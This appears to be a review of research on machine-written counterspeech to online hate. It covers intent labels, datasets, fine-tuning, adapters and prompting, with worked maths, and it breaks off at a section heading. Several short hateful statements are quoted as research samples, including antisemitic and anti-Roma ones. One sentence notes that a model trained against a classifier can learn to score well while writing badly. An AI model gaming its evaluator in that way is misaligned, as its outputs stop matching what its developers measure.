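# Controlling the intent and toxicity of machine-written counterspeech

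## What counterspeech is and what is being controlled

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges or rebuts hateful speech. The hateful post stays up, and the reply answers it in public with facts, a question, an appeal to what people have in common, or a plain statement that the post is wrong. Researchers in natural language processing have trained language models to write such replies since about 2019. By 2022 they were also steering models towards politer and less toxic replies, and in 2023 they began training a model to follow a requested strategy, such as informing or questioning.

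Hate speech has no single agreed definition. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on machine-written counterspeech, uses the United Nations' definition, which covers any communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. The thesis follows two older definitions of counterspeech as non-aggressive text that refutes hate with credible evidence, factual argument and other points of view. Some papers use "counter-narrative" instead, but social scientists also use that word for any account that challenges a dominant view, so "counterspeech" is less ambiguous.

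A good counter-argument is not necessarily good counterspeech. In Bonaldi's example, someone calls for killing all Jews, and the reply objects that there are alternatives, such as converting them to another religion. The reply opposes the killing, but nobody could responsibly post it.

### Who writes it, and why automate it

*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) reviews 100 publications and describes counterspeech by who speaks, how, to whom and for what purpose. The speaker may be a target of the hate, a bystander or a member of an organised group. The intended audience is often someone other than the hateful poster. Undecided bystanders are frequently a better audience because they are still open to persuasion.

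Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) write much of the expert counterspeech. Fact-checkers do related work, under different rules, on hateful claims that also contain falsehoods. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, worked with 12 NGO operators and 11 fact-checkers. The NGO guidelines call for empathy with the fears that may lie under a hateful remark, while the fact-checkers' code calls for precise, non-emotive language. Professionals have different ideas of how a good reply should sound, which is a decent reason to let users choose the kind of reply.

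Automating counterspeech is appealing because the alternatives are poor. Platforms can delete posts and ban users, but Bonaldi notes that users change the spelling of banned words or move elsewhere. Writing replies by hand takes time and expertise, and long exposure to abuse wears people down. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) add that writers risk retaliation and that there is too much toxic content for people to answer.

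Bonaldi envisions a drafting tool with a human editor, who still has a lot of work to do. Martone and colleagues gave their experts 324 drafts from GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. Although the model had received guidelines and reference documents, only about 40% of its drafts were adequate without editing.

### How a fluent reply fails

The *intent* of a reply is the strategy it should follow. *Counterspeeches up my sleeve!* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2023) uses five intents: informative, questioning, denouncing, humorous and positive. One of its examples starts from a post that blames Jews for a list of attacks, including those of 11 September 2001 in New York and July 2005 in London. The informative reply points out that al-Qaeda claimed responsibility for both. The questioning reply asks for proof. The denouncing reply calls the post an unfounded conspiracy theory that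 only harms people, the humorous one asks whether the poster also thinks the Earth is flat, and the positive one says that blaming the wrong people will not end terrorism. A moderator who wanted a reply to mention al-Qaeda's claim would have little use for the other four.

A model can miss the requested intent and still write usable counterspeech. When Gupta and colleagues asked their system for a humorous answer to a post calling women childlike, it produced a question instead. The experts who labelled the output accepted it as valid counterspeech but marked the intent as wrong.

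*Toxicity* is the second property being controlled. In this literature it usually means a classifier's score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a text is to be rude, insulting or hateful. A hostile reply can backfire or put off other people who might have joined in. But the score captures only some of what can be wrong with a reply. The reply about religious conversion contains no swearing or insults, so a classifier that responds mainly to rude wording could easily give it a low score.

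Machine-written replies can also be so generic that they would fit almost any hateful post. Bonaldi names this as a major weakness of language models at the task. Newer models still have this weakness. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, gave a Ministral model only the hateful message and had three native speakers rate its English replies to 25 messages on a five-point scale. The replies scored 4.99 for grammar and fluency and 4.31 for specificity, which means they were on topic. But they scored only 3.24 for cogency, the strength and number of the arguments, and 2.81 for factuality. Factuality here counts how many specific facts a reply offers, not whether they are true.

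Describing the stereotype behind the post to the model helped a lot, but only when the description was detailed. With a one-line statement of the stereotype, factuality fell to 2.37. When the prompt also included how sweeping the generalisation was and the kind of trait it assigned to the group, factuality rose to 4.39 and cogency to 4.57. The sample was only 25 messages, but the detailed prompts also got clearly better ratings in Spanish and Italian.

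The reply "This is hate speech, please stop" clearly denounces the post and has a low toxicity score, so it passes the automatic checks for intent and toxicity, but it is still close to worthless. Martone and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models do roughly this, denouncing the post vaguely without engaging with what it says. Tuning a system only for intent and toxicity does not discourage such replies, because they already meet both targets.

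### The task, formally

Write $x$ for a hateful statement, $c$ for the requested intent and $y$ for a reply. Gupta and colleagues, and after them Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, start from a dataset of triples $(x_i, c_i, y_i)$ and look for a generator that samples

$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, c)$$

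where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The generator is a probability distribution because one post has many acceptable answers. Control means shifting probability towards replies that show intent $c$ and have low toxicity. If $I(y)$ is the intent that a classifier assigns to a reply and $T(y)$ its toxicity score, the two quantities to watch are

$$\text{intent conformity} = \Pr\big[I(y) = c\big], \qquad \text{mean toxicity} = \mathbb{E}\big[T(y)\big]$$

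both averaged over test posts, requested intents and sampled replies.

If a test requests each of $K$ intents equally often for every post, a model that ignores the requested intent $c$ will still have a conformity of $1/K$. Each reply has one label, which matches the request one time in $K$. This baseline is 25% with four intents and 20% with five. If the test set is unbalanced, a model that always produces the most common intent will score above this baseline without controlling anything.

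### Probabilities, fine-tuning and drift

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

A decoding rule then picks a token. It can always take the likeliest, which tends to give repetitive text, or it can draw at random from the few likeliest. The chosen token joins the text and the model repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, and its logarithm a sum:

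$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The product of many small probabilities can be too small for a computer to represent accurately, so nearly all the methods use the sum of log-probabilities instead. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and sequences with values closer to zero are more likely.

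Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of general text and trains it further to reproduce example replies. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,c,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training lowers the total loss by raising the probability the model gives to the examples. The loss has no term for intent or toxicity, so the model learns them only to the extent that the examples show them, and it also learns the examples' vagueness.

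A classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each label, such as "questioning" or "toxic". Researchers throughout this field use classifiers to filter training data, guide generation, compute rewards and evaluate the final output. This is convenient but slightly worrying, because a model trained against a classifier can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly.

One common safeguard limits how far training may carry the model from where it began. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given post and intent is

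$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, c)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, c)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours replies that were unlikely under the old one. If the old model chooses between two replies with equal probability, a new model that splits them 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0.08, and one that splits them 99 to 1 has 0.64. There are far too many possible replies to sum over, so in practice one samples replies from the new model and averages the difference in log-probability between the two models. Swapping the models generally changes the value.

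### Where control can enter

Developers can control the intent and toxicity of a model's replies at four stages. They can choose training examples that are non-toxic and labelled by intent. They can state the intent in the instruction. As the model generates each token, they can raise the probability of tokens that lead towards the wanted property. They can also score the finished replies.

*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) compares four ways of generating replies, which cover most of this list. The first is to prompt a model, and the second is to prompt it for several replies and use classifiers to select the most diverse and relevant. The third is fine-tuning on pairs of hate speech and counterspeech, and the fourth is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise a score on its finished replies. None of the four steers the text token by token.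 Selection and reinforcement learning both score complete replies, but selection only discards the weaker ones, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it generates better replies in future.

### From Generate-Prune-Select to the systems of 2024

Generate-Prune-Select (2021) is a selection method. It generates a large pool of candidate replies for variety, using an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild sentences). It then discards the ungrammatical ones and, for relevance, picks the candidate whose vector representation best suits the hateful post. It has no input for intent. CounterGeDi (2022) controls the reply during generation, using auxiliary models to push word choice towards politeness, emotion or lower toxicity. Gupta and colleagues point out that it did not cover intents such as informing or denouncing.

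Their own system, QUARC (2023), was by their account the first successful one to do so. It rests on the idea that a reply has a content and a manner, and that a network can learn the two separately. Training has two phases. The first uses only replies and their intent labels, with no hateful posts. One encoder produces a vector representation of the content, $z^s$, and another produces a representation of the manner, $z^f$. A "codebook" holds one learned vector $e$ per intent. A decoder must rebuild the reply from $z^s$ and $e$, under the loss

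$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p(y \mid z^s, e) + \lVert z^f - \mathrm{sg}(e)\rVert_2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}(z^f) - e\rVert_2 + \log p(c \mid z^s)\Big]$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant, so one of the two middle terms moves only $z^f$ towards $e$, and the other moves only $e$ towards $z^f$. The last term penalises the content encoder whenever a classifier can tell the intent from $z^s$. Once the content no longer carries the intent, the decoder has to get it from the codebook. In the second phase, the network takes a hateful post, maps it to the content of a suitable reply and combines that with the codebook vector for the requested intent. It feeds the intent vector to the decoder repeatedly, because a decoder that receives it only once may write a sensible reply with the wrong intent.

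QUARC reached an intent conformity of 0.70, against 0.39 for Generate-Prune-Select. The older system is a weak baseline because it had barely any control over intent. Of the 677 replies in the test set, 248 are informative, so a system that always gave an informative answer would score about 0.37 with a perfect classifier. BART, a standard pre-trained model, is a fairer comparison. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same data with the intent given as a prompt, and it scored 0.65. When they skipped QUARC's first phase and used ready-made intent vectors from a classifier, conformity fell only to 0.69, though the replies became more repetitive. Most of the control seems to have come from training on labelled examples with the intent in the input. The codebook added a little control and helped more with the variety of the text.

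Sixty human evaluators also found QUARC better at following intents. In a sample spread evenly over the five intents, they identified the requested intent in 70% of QUARC's replies and 10% of the comparison system's, though agreement among them was only fair. They rated QUARC's replies slightly more toxic, at 2.42 against 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, which Gupta and colleagues list among QUARC's limitations.

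Systems from 2024 addressed both points. Hengle and colleagues dropped the codebook and humour, wrote the intent into a plain-language instruction, and then used reinforcement learning with classifiers for stance, argument quality and toxicity. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, also from 2024, focused on the outcome of a reply, meaning the conversation that follows it.

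By 2026 much of the research had shifted to the information a model is given before it writes, such as the stereotype descriptions that Damo and colleagues supply. More context does not always help. Cima and colleagues tried 36 configurations of an already dated 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding the conversation, the community's style or the user's past posts. Some light combinations of conversation and user history made replies more persuasive to human raters, but several others made them worse. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

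## Choosing the intents and collecting the examples

A model learns what an intent means from labelled replies, so it also learns any confusion in the labels. Later training can sharpen the differences between intents only if the examples show those differences.

### The four usual intents

An *informative* reply corrects or debunks the hateful claim. When a post demanded proof of the Holocaust, Gupta and colleagues' system generated a reply citing the physical evidence of the concentration camps. A *questioning* reply challenges the reasoning, so that the speaker must defend or withdraw the remark. In *ParsCN*, a Persian dataset, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) give the example of someone who hates black people because "they" killed a policeman. The responder asks whether one murderer in a group of ten makes all ten murderers.

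A *denouncing* reply rejects the view without insulting the speaker, as in "You are wrong to think that all Muslims are terrorists." A *positive* reply stays courteous and friendly even when the post is harsh, partly for the sake of readers in the group under attack. A positive reply to the same post might say that Muslims are "just like us".

These categories come from the nine types of reply in *CONAN* (2019), the first large expert-written dataset, which had already proposed using the type as an input to a generator. Gupta and colleagues had too few examples for nine types, so they merged warnings of consequences and accusations of hypocrisy into "denouncing", and appeals to affiliation into "positive".

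They also renamed the "facts" label "informative", because some CONAN replies labelled as facts didn't contain any. One answered a claim about Muslim holy books with "No, it doesn't." With the new name, the annotators didn't have to check every old reply, but the label doesn't guarantee accuracy. Replies labelled "fact-based" can also be inaccurate. One in ParsCN dates Islam to about a thousand years after Mary, when the gap was closer to six hundred.

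### Dropping humour

Hengle and colleagues removed the fifth intent, humour, because they considered it subjective and prone to vague or offensive output. The earlier results support this only in part. Gupta and colleagues' classifier recognised humour in 35 of the 71 replies meant to be humorous (49%), but it recognised positive and denouncing replies barely more often (51% and 52%). Human evaluators had more trouble with humour, labelling it correctly in 12 of 46 judgements and mistaking it for denunciation in 30. But 60 people took part in that evaluation, so the 46 judgements may all concern a single reply.

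The better reason for dropping humour is that a bad joke can easily turn into an insult. Dropping it also has a drawback, since humour and facts were the popular replies to hate against LGBT+ people in a study of YouTube comments that Gupta and colleagues cite.

### IntentCONANv2

Gupta and colleagues' dataset, IntentCONAN, has 6,831 replies to 3,583 hateful statements, and 55% of the statements have only one reply. For those statements, a model can learn to reproduce the reply without using the requested intent.

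Hengle and colleagues' second version, IntentCONANv2, fixes this. It has 3,488 statements with one reply for each of the four intents, for a total of 13,952 replies. A model can no longer predict from the statement alone which of the four replies is the target, so it has to use the intent. The training set has 2,383 statements, the development set 365 and the test set 740.

The annotators first studied a field manual on responding to online abuse. They then had three rules:

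- Each type of reply should have its own core idea, style and purpose.
- A reply should calm the exchange and avoid provoking more hate.
- Threats, name-calling and profanity are forbidden.

The paper's table of target groups has three wrong totals, which anyone can correct by multiplying the number of statements by four.

| Target group | Statements | Printed replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
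| Disabled people | 173 | 304 | 692 |
| People of colour | 306 | 80 | 1,224 |
| Other | 85 | 208 | 340 |

With these corrections, the column adds up to 13,952. The groups are very uneven in size, with 914 statements attacking Muslims and only 29 attacking Asian people.

The mean length of a reply rose from 26.48 to 40.61 tokens. Hengle and colleagues treat length as a sign of a more comprehensive answer, and they particularly wanted to replace very short denouncing and questioning replies. But the extra words can also be padding, as their sample shows.

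### One set of replies

The sample statement is "Gypsies are essentially thieves", a slur against Roma people. The informative reply opens by objecting that stereotyping an entire community for the actions of a few "is unfair and perpetuates discrimination". The positive reply contains almost the same sentence, with "group" in place of "community" and "individuals" added. Both then recommend empathy. The informative reply adds that crime exists in every society, but it gives no evidence about Roma people.

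The questioning reply, from the older dataset, denies the claim and asks whether the speaker inferred it from people's membership of the community. The reply labelled denouncing reads, in full, "Respect and understanding should prevail instead." It doesn't denounce anything, and most readers would probably call it positive.

Supervised fine-tuning on the shared sentence, $s$, raises both $p_\theta(s \mid x, \text{informative})$ and $p_\theta(s \mid x, \text{positive})$, so these words don't train the model to treat the two requests differently. The sentence would also fit a post about almost any other group. If many reply sets look like this, the model can lower its loss by learning one generic objection and adding small markers of intent, such as a question mark or a closing "Let's".

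A classifier trained on the same labels has a related problem. With equally common intents, the best possible estimate of the label for a text $s$ is

$$\Pr(c \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(s \mid c')}$$

If a text is equally common under informative and positive and never occurs under the other two intents, informative and positive each have a probability of one half, and the classifier can only guess between them. Suppose a share $q$ of the informative and positive replies is ambiguous in this way. Those two intents make up half the dataset, and the classifier gets half of the ambiguous cases wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed $1 - q/4$. With $q = 0.4$, the maximum accuracy is 90%.

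Gupta and colleagues found the same overlap across their test set. Of 101 replies requested as positive, their classifier labelled 52 as positive and 40 as informative. Of 104 requested as denouncing, it labelled 37 as informative. Some of these mismatches are the classifier's own errors, since it was right only 75% of the time on the dataset's test replies. But human evaluators, who did not know the requested intent, also mixed up informative, positive and denouncing replies, so the categories themselves seem to overlap. Questions are easier to recognise, probably because of their form.

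### Adding emotions

Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield!*, added a second label to IntentCONANv2. Five annotators marked each reply as anger, disgust, joy, sadness or surprise without seeing its intent. The result, MultiCONAN, has 13,973 labelled replies by its own table, 21 more than the dataset it extends. The intents are still almost balanced, but the combinations are very uneven:

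| | Anger | Disgust | Joy | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 793 | 1,027 | 1,096 | 511 | 72 |
| Questioning | 1,536 | 596 | 106 | 70 | 1,181 |
| Denouncing | 928 | 1,450 | 933 | 133 | 47 |
| Positive | 513 | 231 | 2,509 | 230 | 11 |

Of the 11 replies that are both positive and surprised, seven are in the training set, three in the development set and one in the test set. Seven examples are too few for a model to learn that combination, and its performance can't be judged from one test reply. By contrast, the training set has 1,594 positive and joyful replies.

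The imbalance also inflates emotion scores. Always guessing joy would match 34% of the test labels. Guessing the most common emotion for each intent would match 46%, without reading the post or the reply.

Reply length also varies with emotion. Joyful replies average about 60 tokens, while those labeled as anger, disgust or sadness average between 25 and 35. A classifier could therefore learn to label any long, friendly paragraph as joy.

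Agreement between the annotators was reasonable and improved with practice. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. For the pair of annotators who agreed least, it rose from 0.61 in the first batch to 0.76 in the third.

The definition of anger is a bigger worry. Under the guidelines, annotators had to look for aggression, threats or overt negativity, but the rules of IntentCONANv2 had banned threats and aggressive language. Annotators still marked 3,770 replies as angry. Most of these are probably just firm, but a user who requests "anger" from a model trained on them could reasonably expect something harsher.

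### How many labels to use

Other datasets divide replies differently. *CrowdCounter* (Saha, Datta and colleagues, 2024) uses six types: empathy, humour, questions, warning of consequences, shaming and contradiction. It leaves out facts, citing advice that factual replies are not recommended, although informative replies are the largest class in IntentCONAN. ParsCN also has six types, but it includes facts and leaves out humour. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) describes such schemes as fragmented and hard to compare. A conformity score on four merged intents is not comparable to a score on six narrower ones.

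More labels give users finer control but leave fewer examples of each. They also create more borderline cases, which both datasets handle by allowing a reply to have several labels. Saha and colleagues asked each writer for one type of reply and let them mark any other types that applied. Writers marked other types for 1,115 of 3,435 replies, about a third, which is too many to dismiss as noise. A dataset with one label per reply doesn't record this overlap, and a classifier trained on it may count a reply as a failure when it shows the requested intent along with another.

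*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) labels the hateful post instead of the reply. Its dataset, FactualCS, has 4,784 pairs sorted into misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy, dehumanisation and non-factual hate, such as expressions of disgust. The system matches the style of reply to the category and searches the web for evidence only for posts in the first three categories. Six annotators reached an average kappa of about 0.915 after a pilot of 500 examples and a discussion of the hard cases. This is well above the usual agreement on emotions in MultiCONAN, though the two tasks differ.

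### Balanced or natural frequencies

FactualCS also shows a drawback of balancing intents. About half of its posts are dehumanising or non-factual, and Nath and colleagues' system looks up no evidence for these. A balanced dataset still needs an informative reply to each one. With no claim to correct, the writer may well make a general remark about stereotypes, which would overlap with the positive reply.

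Keeping classes at their natural frequencies avoids forced replies but leaves some classes very small. FactualCS has 212 conspiracy posts, of which only 16 are in the test set and 96 target Jews. A model could therefore learn to associate mentions of Jews with conspiracy theories instead of learning to recognize conspiracy theories.

The balanced design is still better for teaching control, because it forces the model to use the requested intent. It would be even better if writers could skip an intent that makes no sense for a post. Natural frequencies are more informative for deciding which intent to offer a user first.

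### Who writes the replies

CONAN relied on NGO staff. Gupta and colleagues used three specialists in language processing and social media, and they acknowledge that more skilled NGO operators might have done better. Crowd workers are easier to find but need more supervision. Saha and colleagues tested 194 people, accepted 91 and collected replies from 44. Their software rejected replies of five words or fewer, flagged grammatical errors and required a rewrite if a reply nearly matched one that had already appeared more than ten times.

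These checks seem to have worked. The replies scored 0.85 for diversity, against 0.73 and 0.72 for two older crowd-written datasets. Their mean toxicity was slightly higher, at 0.16 against 0.15 and 0.14. Saha and colleagues also wanted to use IntentCONAN, but they could not find the data in its public repository and got no answer to their emails.

Machine-written text is cheaper, and earlier counterspeech datasets already used it. IntentCONAN builds on Multi-Target CONAN, for which NGO experts worked with output from GPT-2, an early language model. Later datasets use models more heavily. *PANDA* (Bennie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first Chinese counterspeech dataset, created by generating replies with language models and using an LLM judge. For ParsCN, three native speakers wrote or adapted 600 pairs, and language models supplied the rest under human curation. Human replies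 got the highest ratings, including 4.21 out of 5 for effectiveness, with GPT-4o and Claude models close behind. These are older models now, so quality alone is no longer a strong argument against machine drafts. A better argument is that drafts from one model tend to share stock phrases, and a generator trained on them will repeat those phrases under every intent.

### Other languages

Labelled data in languages other than English is growing but still limited. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists a dataset of 2,460 Bengali and 2,602 Hindi pairs from Twitter, with strategies such as empathy, humour and warnings of consequences. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) contains about 2,000 dialogues in five languages, many of them translations.

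Translating existing examples saves writing new replies, but the labels may not be right in the new language. Damo and colleagues had annotators label the same 496 hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian, and the annotators marked 434 as explicit hate in English, 379 in Italian and 303 in Spanish. The wording of the translations or the judgement of the annotators could explain the gap, and either would be a reason to check intent labels again in each language. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity also adapted the content of their 150 translated pairs, replacing Western stereotypes with ones that Persian speakers would recognise, such as regional ethnic tensions in place of general racial slurs.

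## Teaching the model to follow a requested intent

When a request for counterspeech doesn't specify an intent, language models reply differently from people. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, compared human replies to offensive comments on news stories with replies from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models used a positive tone in 20.2% of their replies, while people did so in 12.9%. The models asked a counter-question in only 3.3%, compared with 8.9% for people, and were also less hostile. Crowd workers agreed only modestly on which strategy a reply used (a kappa of 0.35), so these shares are rough, but someone who wants a question will rarely get one by default.

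Developers can train the model to follow a requested intent, or they can write the intent into the prompt and rely on the model's existing training.

### CoARL's first phase: explaining the hate

Hengle and colleagues' system, CoARL, starts from FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google had already tuned to follow written instructions. The first of CoARL's two supervised phases teaches the model to explain offensive statements, without any counterspeech, because short posts leave much of their meaning unstated. For example, "Wow, your English is really good!" sounds like a compliment, but a non-white listener may infer that the speaker took them for a foreigner.

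The training data is COBRACORPUS, a collection of offensive statements with free-text explanations. Hengle and colleagues split it into seven tasks:

- how offensive the statement is
- which group it targets
- what the speaker wanted to achieve
- the difference in power between speaker and target
- the implied meaning
- how the targeted people might feel
- how it might affect their thinking, for example through self-doubt

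Each task has its own instruction, such as "Explain the implied meaning underlying the offensive statement", followed by the statement. The model learns all seven together by minimising the sum of their cross-entropy losses:

$$\Theta_m = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{n=1}^{7} L_n(I_n; \Theta)$$

Here $I_n$ is the instruction for task $n$, and $\Theta$ denotes the model's weights, all of which can change in this phase.

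### The second phase: an adapter for replies

Hengle and colleagues then freeze the weights and train an adapter on IntentCONANv2. The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

$A$ compresses an input vector of length $d$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into a correction of the original length. CoARL uses $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, so it doubles the correction before adding it. In FLAN-T5 XXL, $d$ is 4,096, so a full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

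$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model begins the second phase behaving exactly as it did at the end of the first. If both matrices started at zero, their gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn.

The adapter changes only the query and value matrices in the self-attention layers. Queries determine which other tokens a token draws on, and values determine what information it takes from them. Training these matrices can give the word "questioning" in the instruction more influence on the model's reply.

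The model's instruction is to analyse the target group, power dynamics, implied meaning and other aspects "before writing a {INT} counterspeech for the offensive statement: {HS}", where {INT} stands for the intent and {HS} for the post.

This wording is odd because the instruction calls for an analysis, but the training target is only the reply. The model therefore never writes the analysis down, and any use it makes of the first phase has to happen inside the network.

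### What produced the control

Hengle and colleagues compared the system with versions that had parts removed and with other models. The table below includes DialoGPT, an older Microsoft dialogue model built on GPT-2.

| System | Intent conformity |
|---|---|
| Generate-Prune-Select | 0.295 |
| QUARC | 0.745 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.921 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, untuned, no examples | 0.528 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, explanation training only, no examples | 0.518 |
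| CoARL without explanation training | 0.930 |
| CoARL with ordinary fine-tuning instead of the adapter | 0.939 |
| CoARL without reinforcement learning | 0.946 |
| CoARL, complete | 0.944 |

Untuned FLAN-T5 scores above the 0.25 baseline for four intents, so the intent words have some effect on its output, but nearly half the time the output doesn't match the requested intent. Explanation training doesn't improve the score (0.518). Adding the adapter raises it by 43 points.

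The explanation phase might still have prepared the model to learn more from the replies. A model trained without that phase scored 1.4 or 1.6 points lower, depending on whether it also went through reinforcement learning, which the paper leaves unclear. With 2,960 test replies, this gap is a little larger than sampling error would usually produce, but retraining with a different random seed could shift the scores by as much.

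DialoGPT is a much weaker model than FLAN-T5 XXL and had no explanation phase, but it scored 0.921 after ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all the control therefore came from training on labelled replies, four per post, with the intent included in the input. QUARC's earlier results also suggested this.

Explanation training may help more with properties other than following intents. On its own, it lowered the mean toxicity of FLAN-T5's replies from 0.321 to 0.263 and slightly raised their argument quality score. These gains are modest for a phase that updates 11 billion weights, and a developer who only wants the model to follow intents could reasonably skip it.

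### HiPPrO: prefixes for intent, then emotion

Kumar and colleagues built HiPPrO to control both the intent and the emotion of a reply. It also starts from FLAN-T5 XXL, but it learns prefixes, which are extra vectors inside the attention layers, instead of changing the model's weights.

In an attention layer, a token compares its query $q$ with the keys $K$ of the tokens it can see, and takes a weighted average of their values $V$. Prefix tuning adds trainable keys $P_K$ and values $P_V$, as if a few invisible tokens stood before the text. Leaving out scaling constants, the result is

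$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(q\,[P_K; K]^\top\big)\,[P_V; V] = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Attn}(q, K, V) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Attn}(q, P_K, P_V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a fifth of the layer's output comes from the learned vectors and the rest is what the model would have computed anyway.

Kumar and colleagues train the model in two steps. First, they give it the hateful post and the name of the intent, and it learns one set of prefixes for the encoder, which reads the input, and another for the decoder, which writes the reply. They then freeze those prefixes, add the emotion to the input, and train a further set for both the encoder and the decoder. Freezing the first prefixes is meant to keep the model from losing its ability to follow the intent as it learns the emotion.

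They settled on three virtual tokens and report 589,824 trainable parameters, or 0.0052% of the model. This is exactly the size of one set of prefixes, which has a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each at three positions in each of 24 layers. Four separate sets would have about 2.4 million parameters, still a tiny share of the model.

Intent conformity after both steps was 0.928, and the preference training that followed left it at 0.929. Ordinary prefix tuning of the same model without these steps reached only 0.470, which is surprisingly poor given that the model scored 0.391 with no training. HiPPrO's lead doesn't seem to come from having more vectors, because raising the number of virtual tokens from three to ten lowered its conformity to 0.905. Learning one attribute at a time may be that much easier, but the baseline may also have been badly tuned. Prefix-tuned BART scored 0.249, which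 is what a model would get by ignoring the intent. A fairer test would train the same four sets of prefixes at once.

Emotion was harder to control. HiPPrO matched the requested emotion in 70.5% of replies before preference training, while GPT-4 matched it in 79.0% with prompting alone.

These figures don't show whether adapters or prefixes are better. Kumar and colleagues also tested CoARL and measured its intent conformity at 0.380, far below the 0.944 in CoARL's own paper, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

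### Prompting alone

A prompt needs no labelled training set and works with models whose weights are not public. The two papers disagree about how well it controls intent, even for the same model:

| GPT-3.5 | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hengle and colleagues | 0.828 | 0.891 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.309 |

The two teams used different classifiers, and their prompts also differ in ways that probably matter. Hengle and colleagues' prompt first defines the requested intent, then explains what makes a reply relevant, effective and non-toxic. For the version with examples, they picked the three training posts most similar to the new one.

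Kumar and colleagues name the intent and the emotion in their prompt but define neither. They also instruct the model to be respectful and focus on constructive dialogue, whatever the intent, which pushes every reply towards the positive type. They use the same three examples each time, and none is denouncing. Their example of a positive reply includes the claim that immigrant-founded businesses employ over 3.7 million Americans, so it could equally pass as informative. It isn't surprising, then, that examples made conformity worse.

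A careful prompt is therefore a much stronger baseline than one would expect from the figures of 0.3 or 0.5, but fine-tuning still did better in both papers. When 35 evaluators compared the complete CoARL with GPT-3.5, they preferred CoARL for following the intent in 74% of cases, a bigger margin than on any of the other four criteria. The CoARL paper also lists results for GPT-4, but they are identical to GPT-3.5's in every column, so they are probably a copying error and not evidence of how GPT-4 performs.

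Prompting has had mixed results in other studies. *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (2024) tested three ways of prompting for particular types of reply on GPT-2, DialoGPT, FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT. They helped all four models, and ChatGPT performed much better than the other three. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) reports that manually written prompts worked best in this study, but that the models struggled with humorous and rhetorical replies. Lin and colleagues found that naming a strategy, showing examples and adding the news headline could make replies up to 17.6% more novel and diverse. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) concludes that no method is always best, and that prompting a large model has beaten fine-tuning a smaller one in some settings.

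Fine-tuning a small model can be enough if the only goal is to produce the requested type of reply. Saha and colleagues trained four models on CrowdCounter, with and without the type in the prompt. DialoGPT, with about 250 million parameters, followed the requested type more accurately than two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion. Asking for a type made replies more relevant overall, but also more toxic and less well written.

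All of these comparisons are old as of late 2026. GPT-4 is the strongest model in any of them, and a current frontier model with a well-written prompt might match or outperform a fine-tuned model.

### Writing the analysis down

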